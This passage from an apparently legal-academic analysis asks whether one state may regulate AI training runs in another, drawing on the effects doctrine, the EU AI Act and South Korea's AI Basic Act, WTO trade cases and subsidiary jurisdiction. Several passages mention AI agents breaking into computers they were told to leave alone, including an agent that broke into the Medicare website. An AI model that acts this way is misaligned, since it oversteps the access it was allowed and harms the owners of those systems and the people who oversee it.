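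B has some precedent for acting before any damage occurs. In *Gencor*, the Commission blocked the merger before anyone had paid a higher price for platinum. The judges found that the merger would immediately change the market's structure and make later abuses possible. B could argue that a dangerous training run similarly changes the world as soon as it produces a model that could cause a catastrophe.

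The comparison is limited because the merger was likely to reduce competition, whereas the training run in the example will almost certainly cause no accident. *Intel* refers to *probable* effects, and a 1 in 10,000 chance is not probable. These cases support acting early against a likely harm, but much less so against an unlikely one, even if it would be enormous.

Negligence law offers B more help. In *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)* (1966), oil from a ship in Sydney Harbour caught fire and damaged other ships. The judges found that the chance of a fire had been small, but held that a reasonable engineer would have foreseen and prevented it, since stopping the leak would have been easy and cost nothing. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm define risk to include a low probability of disastrous harm. On this view, an accident can be foreseeable even though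 it probably won't happen. But neither text was written to decide which state may legislate, and the 2001 articles put their main duties on the state where the activity takes place.

Some American courts have been strict about what counts as direct. In a 2004 case, the US government challenged an agreement that kept an Israeli company from selling tomato seeds in North America. The government argued that without the agreement, the company might have developed seeds that gave Americans better winter tomatoes. An appeals court found this too uncertain to be a direct effect. Other American courts require only a reasonably close causal link. Under the stricter test, B would struggle to regulate a risk that arises only if someone steals a model, uses it to design a pathogen and successfully releases the pathogen.

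B might instead point to what the risk already costs it. Governments pay to secure computers and stockpile vaccines even in years without an accident. But if this spending were enough, any state could create jurisdiction by spending money on a fear. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about access to American courts in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013). Lawyers and journalists had taken costly precautions because they feared government surveillance, and the Court held that they could not gain the right to sue by spending money to avoid a speculative harm.

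Even if a small risk can be foreseeable and direct, B must still show that it is substantial. In the invented example, whether B qualifies depends on which number the court uses:

| Measure of the effect | Amount | Who could regulate |
|---|---|---|
| B's expected loss each year | $1 million | Probably not B |
| B's loss if the accident happens | $10 billion | B and nearly every other state |
| The world's expected loss each year | $1 billion | Every state, if each can rely on the total |

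The first measure can miss a very large loss if it is spread over many states. States other than H have a combined expected loss of $750 million a year, three quarters of the total. If that loss were spread evenly over 190 states, each would expect to lose about $4 million, and a court that required at least $5 million would find no substantial effect in any of them. *Intel* lets a court add up different parts of one company's conduct, so B could count all of the developer's training runs together. But the effect in that case still had to be in Europe, and nothing in the judgment lets a state count losses that other countries suffer.

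The second measure seems more sensible for catastrophes, since a government planning for a pandemic considers how many people could die, not just the average number of deaths per year. But if a very small chance of a $10 billion loss gives B jurisdiction, almost every other state has it too. States act against the same worldwide cartel after it has raised prices in their markets, whereas here they could all demand changes to a training run that has not hurt anyone.

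Governments would also disagree about the odds of an AI catastrophe. Economists can estimate a cartel's effect by comparing prices before and after it formed, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a probability. One government could put the annual chance at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10 million. If each may rely on its own estimate, the requirement of a substantial effect won't exclude many governments.

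The effects doctrine would therefore be a weak basis for a general power to license foreign training runs. B would have a much better case for a narrower rule aimed at a danger for which there is specific evidence. Suppose tests showed that a particular kind of agent regularly broke into computers that its developer had told it to leave alone. B could then ban the developer from connecting such agents to the open internet without safeguards, because the harm would be fairly likely and the route into B's computers would be direct.

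### Threats to the state's security

The protective principle could let B regulate without showing an effect on its territory. In *United States v. Pizzarusso* (1968), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a Canadian woman who had lied to get an American visa at the consulate in Montreal. The court explained that the protective principle, unlike objective territoriality, does not require an actual effect inside the country. It was enough that lying to consular officials could harm the working of the American government.

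This fits risk better. A state can prosecute a foreign forger before the forged banknotes circulate, so perhaps it can also act before an AI system disables its power grid. Governments have started to describe AI accidents as this kind of risk. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* quotes a report by the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cybersecurity agency, that lists "the unintended actions of AI agents and model testing" as a new threat.

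But forgery and visa fraud are aimed at the state's own functions, while a developer in H that skips a safety test isn't aiming at B and may never have thought about it. B would have to extend the principle from deliberate attacks to carelessness that endangers national security. It could reasonably argue for this when the danger is to government computers, weapons or the state's survival, but job losses and misleading chatbots would be too far from what the principle traditionally covers. Many other states could also make the same claim, so the principle would do little to limit which states could regulate.

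### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI law includes an effects rule. Article 4 of the AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, extends the Act to conduct abroad that affects the domestic market or users in South Korea. Unlike the EU AI Act, which mostly bases jurisdiction on the sale or use of a system in Europe, Article 4 bases it on the effect. It doesn't require the effect to be direct, substantial or foreseeable.

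Korean judges may add those conditions to the AI Basic Act. Korea's competition law has nearly the same wording, and in a 2014 case about air cargo surcharges, the Supreme Court read it as covering only direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effects. If the court read the Act the same way, most of the difficulties about risk would return.

The Act's main safety duties apply to systems that are trained with at least 10^26 computing operations and meet other criteria set by the government. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a process for handling safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. Separate rules require companies to tell users when they are dealing with certain kinds of AI and to label some AI-generated material.

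A foreign company must appoint a representative in South Korea if it meets any of several thresholds, including total annual revenue of one trillion won, AI service revenue of 10 billion won, or an average of one million daily users in the country. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and when the Act came into force, the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

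So the Act claims a wide reach but uses it lightly. It defines an AI developer as someone who develops *and provides* AI, which may leave out a company that only uses a model internally. It could therefore be unclear whether the Act would cover an agent like the one that broke into the Medicare website, even if the break-in had happened in Seoul. Article 4 refers to the market and users, so it fits poorly with a pandemic that would mostly kill people who had never used the model. The Act is evidence that a state will claim jurisdiction over AI based on effects, but it is mostly aimed at companies that already do business in South Korea.

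### The Philippine climate inquiry

The Philippine Commission on Human Rights dealt with a much more widespread harm. In 2015, Greenpeace Southeast Asia, other organisations and typhoon survivors asked it to investigate about fifty large fossil fuel and cement producers, most of them foreign. Typhoon Haiyan had killed more than 6,000 people in the Philippines two years earlier. The petitioners relied on research that traced roughly a fifth of historical industrial emissions to these companies' products, though nobody could trace any single death to a particular company.

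Several companies objected that the Commission had no authority over businesses outside the Philippines. They also argued that the constitution limited it to civil and political rights, and that climate policy was a matter for governments. The Commission answered that Filipinos were suffering the alleged harm in the Philippines, and that it was conducting a fact-finding inquiry rather than a trial. The companies largely stayed away from the hearings it held in Manila, New York and London.

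The campaign group Plan B argued more broadly to the Commission that if a state fails in its duty to prevent environmental damage to other countries, the affected states should have jurisdiction over the activity. This would help B, but it meets the same objection as the polluted river, because a claim against H does not by itself give B authority over H's developer.

In its 2022 report, the Commission found that the companies had known early on that their products were dangerous and had deliberately obscured the science. It concluded that they could be legally liable for this. But it could not itself hold them liable, award damages or order anyone to cut emissions, because the Philippine Supreme Court had ruled in 1991 that the Commission may investigate but may not decide cases like a court.

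The inquiry therefore gives only weak support to a power to legislate. But B could hold a similar inquiry without settling the argument about jurisdiction, because collecting evidence and publishing findings do not impose a rule on anyone in H. B could invite the developer's engineers to testify and ask its own scientists to estimate the risk.

After an accident, B's law might also apply in H's own courts. In December 2025, survivors of another typhoon, Odette, sued Shell in London, relying on Philippine law. In compensation claims, courts in many countries routinely apply the law of the place where the damage occurred. If H's courts did the same, people in B could sue a developer in H under B's law, but only after they had suffered the damage.

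## The case from market access: conditions on what may be sold

A developer that sells its model in B acts in B, wherever it trained the model. B could therefore regulate the sale and admit only models that an outside tester examined during training. B would not have to prove that a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident is a substantial effect, because the sale is itself a territorial connection. The EU regulates AI this way, and Australia plans to.

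### Two ways to write the same rule

Joanne Scott (2014) named this technique *territorial extension* in *Extraterritoriality and Territorial Extension in EU Law*. It requires a relevant connection with the state's territory, such as a sale or a landing at an airport, but officials look at what happened abroad to decide whether the company has complied. She calls a law extraterritorial if it imposes duties on people who have no such connection. Scott found that the EU very rarely passes extraterritorial laws but often uses territorial extension.

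B could write its AI law either way:

- **Extraterritorial:** no one may train a model above a certain size without an outside test.
- **Territorial extension:** no one may sell a model above that size in B unless it had an outside test during training.

Engineers in H would do the same work under both versions, but the second lets the developer avoid the duty by staying out of B. International law gives foreign companies no right to sell in B beyond what B has promised in trade agreements. Defenders of the technique conclude that B is regulating only at home.

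That conclusion would justify too much, because almost any law can be worded as a condition of sale. B could refuse products from any company that pays its staff in H less than B's minimum wage, or that lets them criticise B's government. Ryngaert (2015) warns in *Whither Territoriality?* that territory can become a mere trigger for what is in effect quasi-universal jurisdiction. The EU seems to recognise the problem in other states' laws, since Scott notes that it has criticised both techniques in American law.

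A better guide is how closely the foreign conduct relates to the product being sold. If B checks whether a model helps people design pathogens, that is ordinary product safety, like testing the brakes on an imported car. If B asks how the developer trained the model, it regulates a foreign process, but that process made the product its citizens are buying. If B refuses a harmless model because the developer keeps a more dangerous one in its laboratory, B is using access to its market almost entirely to influence what the developer does abroad.

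European judges have accepted rules about foreign processes. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that an exporter sending cattle by road from Germany to Uzbekistan had to plan the whole journey, including the part outside the EU, to meet European animal welfare rules. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Comparing Extraterritoriality in the EU* quotes Scott's reading of that case, that "no presumption against extraterritorial extension operates in EU law". American courts do apply such a presumption, as in *Morrison* and *Kiobel*. The Court of Justice was more careful in a 2019 case about Google, where it refused to hold that EU law always requires a search engine to remove links worldwide, because countries balance privacy and freedom of information differently. It still left member states free to order worldwide removal.

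### Shrimp and sea turtles

World trade law has dealt with the same technique. Shrimp trawlers accidentally catch sea turtles, which can drown in the nets. The United States required its own trawlers to use turtle excluder devices, which let the turtles escape. A 1989 law, Section 609, also banned shrimp imports from countries without a comparable programme, and from May 1996 the government applied the ban worldwide. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The shrimp was the same whether or not a turtle had died, so the ban concerned only how it was caught.

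The main treaty on trade in goods generally forbids import bans, but Article XX makes exceptions, including one for measures "relating to the conservation of exhaustible natural resources". The panel that first heard the dispute held that the exceptions did not cover measures that made market access depend on another government's policies. In 1998 the WTO Appellate Body, which heard appeals from such panels, reversed that ruling. It reasoned that such conditions may be a common feature of the measures that Article XX protects, and that the panel's reading would make most of the exceptions useless.

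The Appellate Body then found a "sufficient nexus" between the turtles and the United States because all five species spend time in American waters, although some populations never go there. It expressly left open whether Article XX(g) has a territorial limit. B could argue that a worldwide AI hazard reaches its territory at least as surely as the turtles reach American waters, although the turtles had actually been there and the accident has not happened.

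A later dispute suggests that even a state that expects no harm to itself might be able to justify a market condition. The EU banned most seal products, largely because Europeans objected to how hunters killed the animals in places such as Canada and Norway. According to Ryngaert, a WTO panel accepted that public morality could in principle justify the ban, though it found that the EU had not applied it even-handedly. The EU's connection to the hunts was its public's objection to them. If that is enough, a market condition could probably cover almost any foreign practice.

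The United States still lost the shrimp case because of how it had applied the law. American officials certified only countries that had adopted essentially the same programme as their own, and ignored other ways of protecting turtles. They refused shrimp caught with approved devices if it came from the waters of an uncertified country. The Appellate Body thought the United States cared more about changing other governments' policies than about saving turtles. The United States had also negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas, but had not seriously tried to negotiate one with the four countries that complained.

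The American government then changed its guidelines and joined talks on a treaty for the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia. Malaysia challenged the ban again and lost. In 2001 the WTO Appellate Body accepted a condition that foreign programmes be "comparable in effectiveness". It also held that the United States had to negotiate in good faith but did not have to reach an agreement, since otherwise any country in the talks could veto the measure by refusing to sign.

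Under the two reports, B should offer H serious talks before it closes its market, but H cannot block the rule merely by letting the talks fail. B should also accept other safety methods that work as well as its own. Because H has no AI programme to compare, B should judge each developer separately, so that a careful company does not lose access because its government does nothing.

*WTO Appellate Body assailed for usurping jurisdiction* (Raghavan, 1998) describes members responding to the 1998 report by accusing the Appellate Body, in unusually harsh language, of exceeding its powers and making political decisions. The report also covers only trade in goods. An AI model that customers use over the internet is probably a service, and the WTO's services agreement has no exception for natural resources. It does allow measures *necessary* to protect life or health, but that test is stricter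 than "relating to", and B would have to explain why no milder measure would be enough.

### The charge on whole flights

The EU's attempt to charge foreign airlines for their emissions is a better test of what happens when other governments refuse to accept that a market condition is domestic. From 2012, an EU directive required airlines to surrender emission allowances for the whole of every flight that took off or landed at a European airport. An airline flying from San Francisco to Paris would need allowances for fuel burned over Nevada and Canada. The EU acted after talks stalled in the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel.

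American airlines and their trade association challenged the directive and lost in the Court of Justice of the European Union (*Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)*, 2011). According to Ryngaert's summary, the court reasoned that the scheme infringed neither the principle of territoriality nor the sovereignty of other states, because it applied to an airline only when its aircraft was physically in a member state, where the EU's jurisdiction is unlimited.

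Ryngaert objects that an airline can hardly choose to avoid a market as important as Europe. He also objects that the strictest law displaces the laws of countries with equal or stronger connections, such as those the plane flies over for most of the journey. Yet he ends the article by asking whether people should be grateful that most global problems have at least a weak territorial link somewhere, since this lets someone act when international negotiations fail. B would make the same argument about H's developer.

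The court's ruling did not persuade other governments. ICAO's governing council had already adopted a declaration against the scheme in November 2011. In February 2012, China, India, Russia, the United States and others met in Moscow and listed possible countermeasures. China forbade its airlines to take part without government approval, and in November 2012 the United States passed a law letting its transport secretary forbid American airlines to take part. Under *Hartford Fire*, two countries' laws do not conflict if a company can obey both, which these measures were designed to make impossible.

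The directive allowed the European Commission, the EU's executive, to exempt incoming flights from a country that took its own measures against those flights' emissions. Scott calls this design "action-forcing contingent unilateralism", meaning that the EU acts alone to push others into acting and is ready to withdraw when they do.

In November 2012 the Commission proposed suspending the scheme for flights to and from countries outside Europe, and a 2013 law did so. Flights within Europe remained covered. In 2016 ICAO agreed on a worldwide scheme, which requires airlines to buy carbon offsets only for emissions above a baseline. The EU extended the exemption several times, and a 2023 law carried it to the end of 2026, so the airline flying from San Francisco to Paris still needed no EU allowances for the trip that year. That law also required the Commission to assess the ICAO scheme by July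 2026, with a view to covering departing flights from 2027 if the ICAO scheme fell short.

The EU won its case but then gave up most of what it had won. Its pressure may have helped to produce the ICAO scheme, which is weaker than the EU's, although nobody can know what ICAO would have agreed without it. The judgment came from the EU's own court, so it is good evidence of how European judges understand territory, but given the reaction abroad, it does little to show that other states agree.

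### The reach of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers any *provider* that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A provider is roughly the company that develops the product and offers it under its own name. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) lists the other companies that Article 2 covers: those that put a system into service in the EU, those based there that use one, and those whose system's output is used there. For example, a firm in India that ranks job applicants for a German employer is covered even if the software runs only on the firm's own servers.

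The Act's rules for general-purpose models cover training. The Act presumes that a model carries *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of South Korea's threshold. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass this figure, which can be before training ends. It must document how it trained the model and on what data. It must also test the model, protect it against theft, and assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from its development. The Act does not limit these duties to work done in Europe.

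These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require access to it, including to source code. It can order a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. By December 2026, the Commission had held these powers for only four months, and the EU's courts had not had time to rule on how far they extend to training abroad.

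The fine is probably a more useful threat than withdrawal. If a model gives dangerous advice, taking it off the European market protects Europeans from most of that advice. But if the danger is that someone steals the model from a data centre in H, or that the developer loses control of it, withdrawal deprives Europeans of the product and barely reduces the risk, because the model is still in H. A market condition prevents a worldwide accident only if the developer cares enough about the market to change how it operates at home.

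### What the Act misses

A developer that never offers its model in the EU is mostly not covered by the EU's AI Act. The Act's clause on output used in the EU applies to AI *systems*, whereas its duties on systemic risk apply to providers that have placed a *model* on the EU market. And if a terrorist on another continent designs a pathogen with a model's help and the disease then spreads to Europe, the model's output has not been used in the EU in the ordinary sense.

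Yew and colleagues use the word *avoision* for conduct that follows the letter of a law but defeats its purpose, and they expect some firms to practise it by distancing their products from the EU market. The Commission's 2025 guidelines cover one version of this. If a developer clearly excludes Europe and another company builds the model into a product it sells there, the second company counts as the model's provider. The safety duties then fall on a company that did not train the model and may know little about it.

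Models that a developer uses only inside its own organisation are a harder case, on which lawyers can reasonably disagree. On a strict reading, placing a model on the market means supplying it to somebody in the EU, so a developer that only uses its model internally has not placed it on the market. Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. A separate exemption covers systems and models made solely for scientific research. Yew and colleagues compare it with Japan's use of a research exemption to kill about 330 whales a year.

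The broader reading starts from recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble. It exempts a company's own model from the duties if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This implies that the duties cover some internal use. The Commission's guidelines support this reading. Their examples of placing a model on the market include internal use that is essential to a service for third parties or that affects the rights of people in the EU.

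If the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare website had instead broken into a French hospital's server, the Act's model duties would not have covered the agent on the strict reading, because OpenAI had not offered it to anyone. On the broad reading they might have, since patients' rights were at stake, but probably only once the harm had begun. Neither reading gives Europe much control over a model that a developer has finished training, keeps in-house and has not yet used for anything that affects Europe.

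Timing is a problem even for models that are eventually sold. The notification duty depends on a company already having obligations during training, when it has placed nothing on the market and might later decide not to. A developer could train a model, use it internally for a year and only then choose whether to enter Europe. Its conduct during that year would become relevant to compliance if it entered, but the EU would have little basis for asking about it if the developer stayed out.

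### Copyright as a test case

Copyright is the area in which the EU has gone furthest towards governing training done abroad. Training a model involves copying large amounts of text and images. A 2019 directive lets companies in the EU copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not reserved the right. Other countries' rules vary widely. *Location Is All You Need* (Rättzén, 2024) describes the resulting loophole, in which a developer can copy the works in a country where this is lawful and then sell the finished model in countries where the same copying would have been an infringement.

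Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for respecting copyright owners' reservations of rights. Under Recital 106, this applies wherever the copying took place, so that no provider gains an advantage in the European market by following lower standards elsewhere. The rule is therefore meant to let a photographer in Lyon who has reserved her rights keep her pictures out of a training run in Texas if the developer wants to sell the model in France.

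The legal basis for this is weaker than it looks. EU copyright law is territorial, so copying in Texas does not infringe it. A developer could argue that a policy of complying with EU copyright law need not cover copying done outside the EU. Recital 106 is plainly meant to cover such copying, but under settled EU case law a recital cannot create a duty that the articles do not contain. Shemtov (2026), in *Against Extraterritorial Reach*, likewise argues that the EU's use of market access to extend copyright standards has uncertain legal foundations and may not achieve its aims.

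Rättzén worries about how many countries may adopt such laws. Brazil has indicated that it wants to follow the EU, as many countries did with data protection, and a developer could end up facing several copyright laws for one training run. These laws would not conflict in the *Hartford Fire* sense, because no country requires a developer to copy photographs, and a developer could comply with all of them by leaving out anything that any of them protects. But the strictest country would then decide what goes into models used everywhere. The same would happen with safety tests, although applying the strictest rule everywhere may be easier to defend for safety than for copyright.

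Britain has debated taking the same step. In January 2025 the House of Lords voted to make AI companies with links to the United Kingdom comply with British copyright law wherever they train their models, but the House of Commons later removed the provision. Getty Images was also suing Stability AI in London over the use of its pictures. Stability answered that it had trained its model outside the country, and Getty dropped the claim about training during the trial. In November 2025 the High Court ruled at first instance that the finished model was not an infringing copy because it did not store the pictures.

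Shemtov argues that Britain should not regulate AI training done abroad. He says such a rule would fit badly with international law and copyright's territorial character, discourage investment and limit the country's access to advanced AI. Rättzén is more open to closing the loophole for training abroad but wants states to do it by treaty. He cites international patent agreements, which let the owner of a patented process block imports of products made with it abroad. Governments could also regulate what models produce instead of the data used to train them.

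The argument that the EU rule and the British proposal overreach is fairly strong for copyright, because states have long agreed that each decides what people may copy on its territory, and a permissive country mainly affects owners' income. The argument is weaker for dangerous training runs, because states have never agreed that each may decide how much physical danger to impose on the others. But a market condition is easier to justify for copyright in one respect, because the EU wants fair competition among models sold in Europe, which ties its reason for acting to the sale. A government worried about an accident in H cares about the training run even if the developer sells nothing.

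### Markets that developers can do without

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term *Brussels Effect* in 2012 for the way EU rules spread to the rest of the world through companies that want to sell in Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung applied the idea to the draft AI Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They distinguished a *de facto* effect, in which companies also sell the compliant product outside the EU, from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments copy the law. They tentatively expected both for parts of the Act, but their forecast predates the final rules on general-purpose models.

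A state's rules for products sold in its market lead companies to sell compliant products everywhere only if several conditions hold. The market has to be large enough that companies comply instead of leaving, and the regulator has to be competent and stricter than others. Customers must keep buying even if the rules make products more expensive or worse. Making two versions must also cost more than selling the compliant one everywhere.

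Rules on training tend to meet the last condition. A developer can easily switch on a content filter for European users only, but training a model twice, with and without European precautions, would be very expensive. If it wants to sell the model in Europe, it has to take the precautions in its only training run, and the whole world benefits. But it can keep a particular model out of Europe. Meta did this in 2024 with the Llama 3.2 models that process images, which it did not license to companies and individuals based in the EU.

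Few states have a market like Europe's. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) describes an expert meeting whose participants hoped for a "London Effect" from a bill the British government was then planning. They did not want Britain to rely on its market alone, and suggested that the law also cover companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the country, and that Britain accept credible assurances from foreign regulators where possible. The first proposal relies on the effects doctrine and shares its difficulties with small risks. The second resembles the WTO's test of comparable effectiveness, and would let a smaller state rely on the work of a larger state's regulators.

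B is in a much worse position than Britain. If complying costs a developer more than it earns in B, the developer will leave. B could instead admit only models that meet the EU's rules, which would cost the developer nothing extra while it sells in Europe. But B would then be adopting Europe's judgement about how much danger is acceptable. B could also form a common market for AI with other small states. That might work, since many of the EU's members are small, but it requires states to agree, and B considered acting alone because they had not reached that kind of agreement.

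The power to set conditions therefore depends on how much a country's people buy, which has little to do with how much danger they face. A pandemic that began with an AI model could kill more people in a poor country with few hospitals than in a rich one, yet the poor country's market would give it almost no influence over the developer. It might benefit from European rules while they last, but its citizens would have no vote if the EU decided to weaken those rules to attract investment.

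## The case for stepping in when home states fail

B's market is too small to influence H's developer, and its share of the risk is probably too small to count as an effect. Cedric Ryngaert has proposed another basis for regulation, called subsidiary jurisdiction, which depends less on B's own connection than on H's failure to act. When the state with the strongest connection neglects a problem that matters to the whole world, a bystander may regulate in its place.

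### Ryngaert's test

Ryngaert starts from the rule of reason, which would normally tell B to leave the training run to H, the state with the stronger connection. Ryngaert agrees that B should defer, but only on conditions, which amount to a test in five steps:

1. B consults other states, and arguably also the foreign people and companies it would regulate.
2. It asks whether another state has closer connections with the activity and is therefore better placed to regulate it.
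3. It asks whether that state has failed to do so.
4. It asks whether the failure harms the global interest.
5. It checks whether an international body already regulates and supervises the activity.

A state with no territorial connection to AI development "could, and perhaps even should" regulate as a sort of trustee of mankind if the home state is better placed to act but has failed to, the failure harms the world, and no international body is in charge. Under this test, the outside state has no reason to step in if the home state has acted or if the failure harms only the outside state.

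At the third step, H only has to be able and willing to deal with the problem genuinely, in a way that serves the international community, even if B would have dealt with it differently. If H made developers pay for any damage, while B would have preferred safety tests, B should probably not step in. Whether H can have a good reason for doing nothing is a separate question.

Ryngaert offers this as a proposal for how states should behave. Even for war crimes and torture, where he finds the most support for it, he thinks it is too early to say that the law requires subsidiarity. In *Unilateral Jurisdiction and Global Values*, Ryngaert (2015) describes unilateral action for the common good as a legal grey zone. He concedes that on a traditional view, in which international law rests on what states have agreed to, a claim that fits none of the accepted principles is illegal until treaties or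 custom recognise it.

Ryngaert is more cautious about states with no link at all in his 2020 book. In *Ryngaert’s Selfless Intervention*, a summary of the book, he suspects that the law still requires some territorial connection, since otherwise territorial jurisdiction would become universal jurisdiction. But he argues that a weak link can be enough if the rule serves a common interest, preferably one that international instruments recognise. For example, the goals of the Paris Agreement could support a trade restriction aimed at climate change. He doubts the legality of American sanctions on foreigners who trade with sanctioned foreigners, because the link is weak and other states may not share the aim.

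B would therefore have to combine a weak connection, such as a few customers or the risk to its population, with an interest that other states have already recognised.

### Trusteeship and common concern

Two other legal scholars supplied much of the vocabulary for this argument. In a 2013 article, Eyal Benvenisti called sovereigns "trustees of humanity". Governments constantly make decisions that affect foreigners who have no vote. He argues that governments should consider those foreigners' interests, hear their views and give them reasons for the decisions, though they may still put their own citizens first.

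This is mostly a criticism of H. A government that ignores three quarters of the loss from an accident because it falls on foreigners is behaving as Benvenisti says a trustee should not. But his argument does not transfer H's powers to B. When a trustee neglects a family's property, the beneficiaries can ask a court to replace him, but they may not appoint themselves. States have no such court, so Ryngaert would let a bystander take on the role. B would then owe H's people the same duties, including hearing them and giving them reasons for its decisions.

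Thomas Cottier has tried to turn the phrase "common concern of humankind" into a legal principle. The UN General Assembly recognised climate change as a "common concern of mankind" in 1988. The better-known idea of a common *heritage* covers places outside every state's territory, such as the deep seabed, whereas a common concern can arise from what people do inside a single state. Under Cottier's principle, states would have duties to cooperate with each other, to take measures at home, and to help secure compliance when others do not act, if necessary through measures that reach abroad.

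The last of these comes close to what B wants. But Cottier's principle is still largely a proposal, and its second duty would also bind B, so B could not demand outside tests from H's developer while exempting its own laboratories.

Neither idea solves the problem that H has not agreed. In a chapter for Sela and Amir's *Extraterritorialities in Occupied Worlds*, Ryngaert responds to this problem with a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing their place in it. Ryngaert argues that states that did not know their own position would accept some basic rules against disasters, and that this hypothetical consent can substitute for the real consent they now withhold out of self-interest.

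The invented figures support this argument. Suppose there are 200 states, and each has an equal chance of turning out to be any of them. The precautions cost $400 million a year and prevent an expected loss of $1 billion, so each state could expect to pay $2 million and save $5 million. Any sensible government would accept that. But it could agree to the precautions without agreeing that B may impose them. A state that might turn out to be H, with 199 foreign governments entitled to give orders to its companies, might well prefer to leave enforcement to a common agency.

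### What states already do

Ryngaert finds subsidiarity in the practice of universal jurisdiction over grave crimes. The International Criminal Court hears a case only if the states with jurisdiction are unwilling or unable to deal with it genuinely, and several countries apply a similar idea to their own prosecutions. When Ryngaert surveyed the practice in the mid-2010s, Belgium, Spain and Switzerland had written it into legislation. Austrian courts applied it as a matter of prudence, and prosecutors in Germany, the United Kingdom and Scandinavia used it as a guide. For example, British prosecutors preferred to send genocide suspects back to Rwanda for trial, even though British courts had jurisdiction.

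Two Spanish cases from 2009 show how a court can consider the home state's response when deciding whether to proceed. A court dismissed a case against seven Israeli officials over the killing of a Hamas commander because Israel had dealt with the matter itself. In a case against six former American officials over abuses at Guantánamo Bay, the judge first sent the United States a formal request so that he could decide whether Spain should defer. The first three steps of Ryngaert's test would require B to do roughly the same.

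But this practice helps B less than it seems to. Spain already had jurisdiction over torture and war crimes under the universality principle, and its judges used subsidiarity to decide when not to exercise it. Ryngaert himself describes subsidiarity here as a restraining device. B has no universal jurisdiction over careless AI training, and subsidiarity cannot supply it, because it only determines which of several states with jurisdiction should act first.

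*Forum of necessity* is a better precedent in this respect because it expands a state's powers. When a victim has no reasonable chance of suing elsewhere, this doctrine lets a court hear a case it would normally have to turn away. The European Commission told the US Supreme Court in *Kiobel* that courts in at least ten EU countries could do this. In 2012 a court in The Hague used the doctrine to award damages to a doctor whom Libya had imprisoned for allegedly infecting children with HIV. In the same year, a Quebec court refused to hear a case brought by Congolese victims against a mining company because they had not shown that they had nowhere else to sue.

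Forum of necessity, however, concerns whether a court may hear a case, not whose rules apply to it. It could help people in B sue H's developer after an accident if H's courts refused to hear the case, but it would not let B's parliament decide how the developer must train its models.

Port-state control is the closest parallel. On the high seas, a ship is normally under the authority of the state whose flag it flies, and some flag states take little interest in what their ships do. Article 218 of the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea therefore lets a state investigate and prosecute a foreign ship in its port for illegally discharging oil on the high seas, even if none of the oil came near its coast. Under Article 228, the port state must suspend its case if the flag state brings its own within six months, unless the discharge did major damage to a coastal state or the flag state has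 repeatedly failed to enforce the rules.

This is almost exactly subsidiary jurisdiction. The state with the strongest connection gets the first chance to act, and loses its priority if it has a record of neglect. But a treaty gives the port state the power to enforce pollution standards that governments have already negotiated. B would have neither a common standard nor a treaty. It would also have nothing in its territory to act against, unless the developer kept an office or a bank account there.

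### Two acts that became treaty law

States sometimes act before a treaty gives them the right to. In March 1967 the Liberian-registered tanker *Torrey Canyon*, carrying about 119,000 tons of crude oil, ran aground on a reef between Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly, outside British territorial waters. After attempts to refloat the ship failed and it began to break up, British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. Britain had no clear legal right to destroy a foreign ship on the high seas, but no government protested.

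Two years later, states agreed on a convention that lets a coastal state intervene on the high seas when a shipping accident threatens it with major pollution. The coastal state must consult the flag state first, except in an extreme emergency. Its measures must be proportionate to the danger, and it must pay compensation if they do more damage than reasonably necessary.

The Canadian case was more controversial. In 1969 an American tanker, the *Manhattan*, sailed through the ice of the Northwest Passage to test whether companies could ship Alaskan oil that way. Canada's parliament responded in 1970 with a law to prevent pollution from ships within 100 nautical miles of its Arctic coast, far beyond its territorial sea. The United States objected that international law did not allow this. Canada seems to have doubted its legal position too, since it withdrew disputes about the law from the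 jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. In 1982, Article 234 of the Convention on the Law of the Sea gave coastal states a right to regulate pollution from ships in ice-covered waters, which largely settled the matter in Canada's favour.

Canada's case helps B more than the *Torrey Canyon* does. Britain was dealing with a wreck that was already leaking oil, but Canada legislated because of a risk, before any tanker had caused a spill in its Arctic waters. Other states eventually accepted this.

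Canada's case still differs greatly from B's. An oil spill off the Canadian Arctic would mostly hurt Canada, so it was clear which state should act, but the risk from H's training run doesn't fall mainly on any one state. Canada also regulated ships at sea, where no population lives under laws of its own choosing, whereas B would regulate people at work inside H. Criddle's objection from self-determination therefore applies much more strongly to B.

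The *Torrey Canyon* and the Arctic law are also a selective sample, well known because other states came to accept them. Ryngaert adds Iceland, which extended its fishing limits from 1952 onwards and fought the "Cod Wars" with Britain over them before the law of the sea gave every coastal state a similar zone. The EU also acted unilaterally for a common good when it charged for whole flights, but it gave up charging for most of them under pressure. An illegal act sometimes becomes the first step towards a new rule, but B cannot know in advance whether its own act will, and until a new rule emerges it may be breaking the law.

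### H and B take the test

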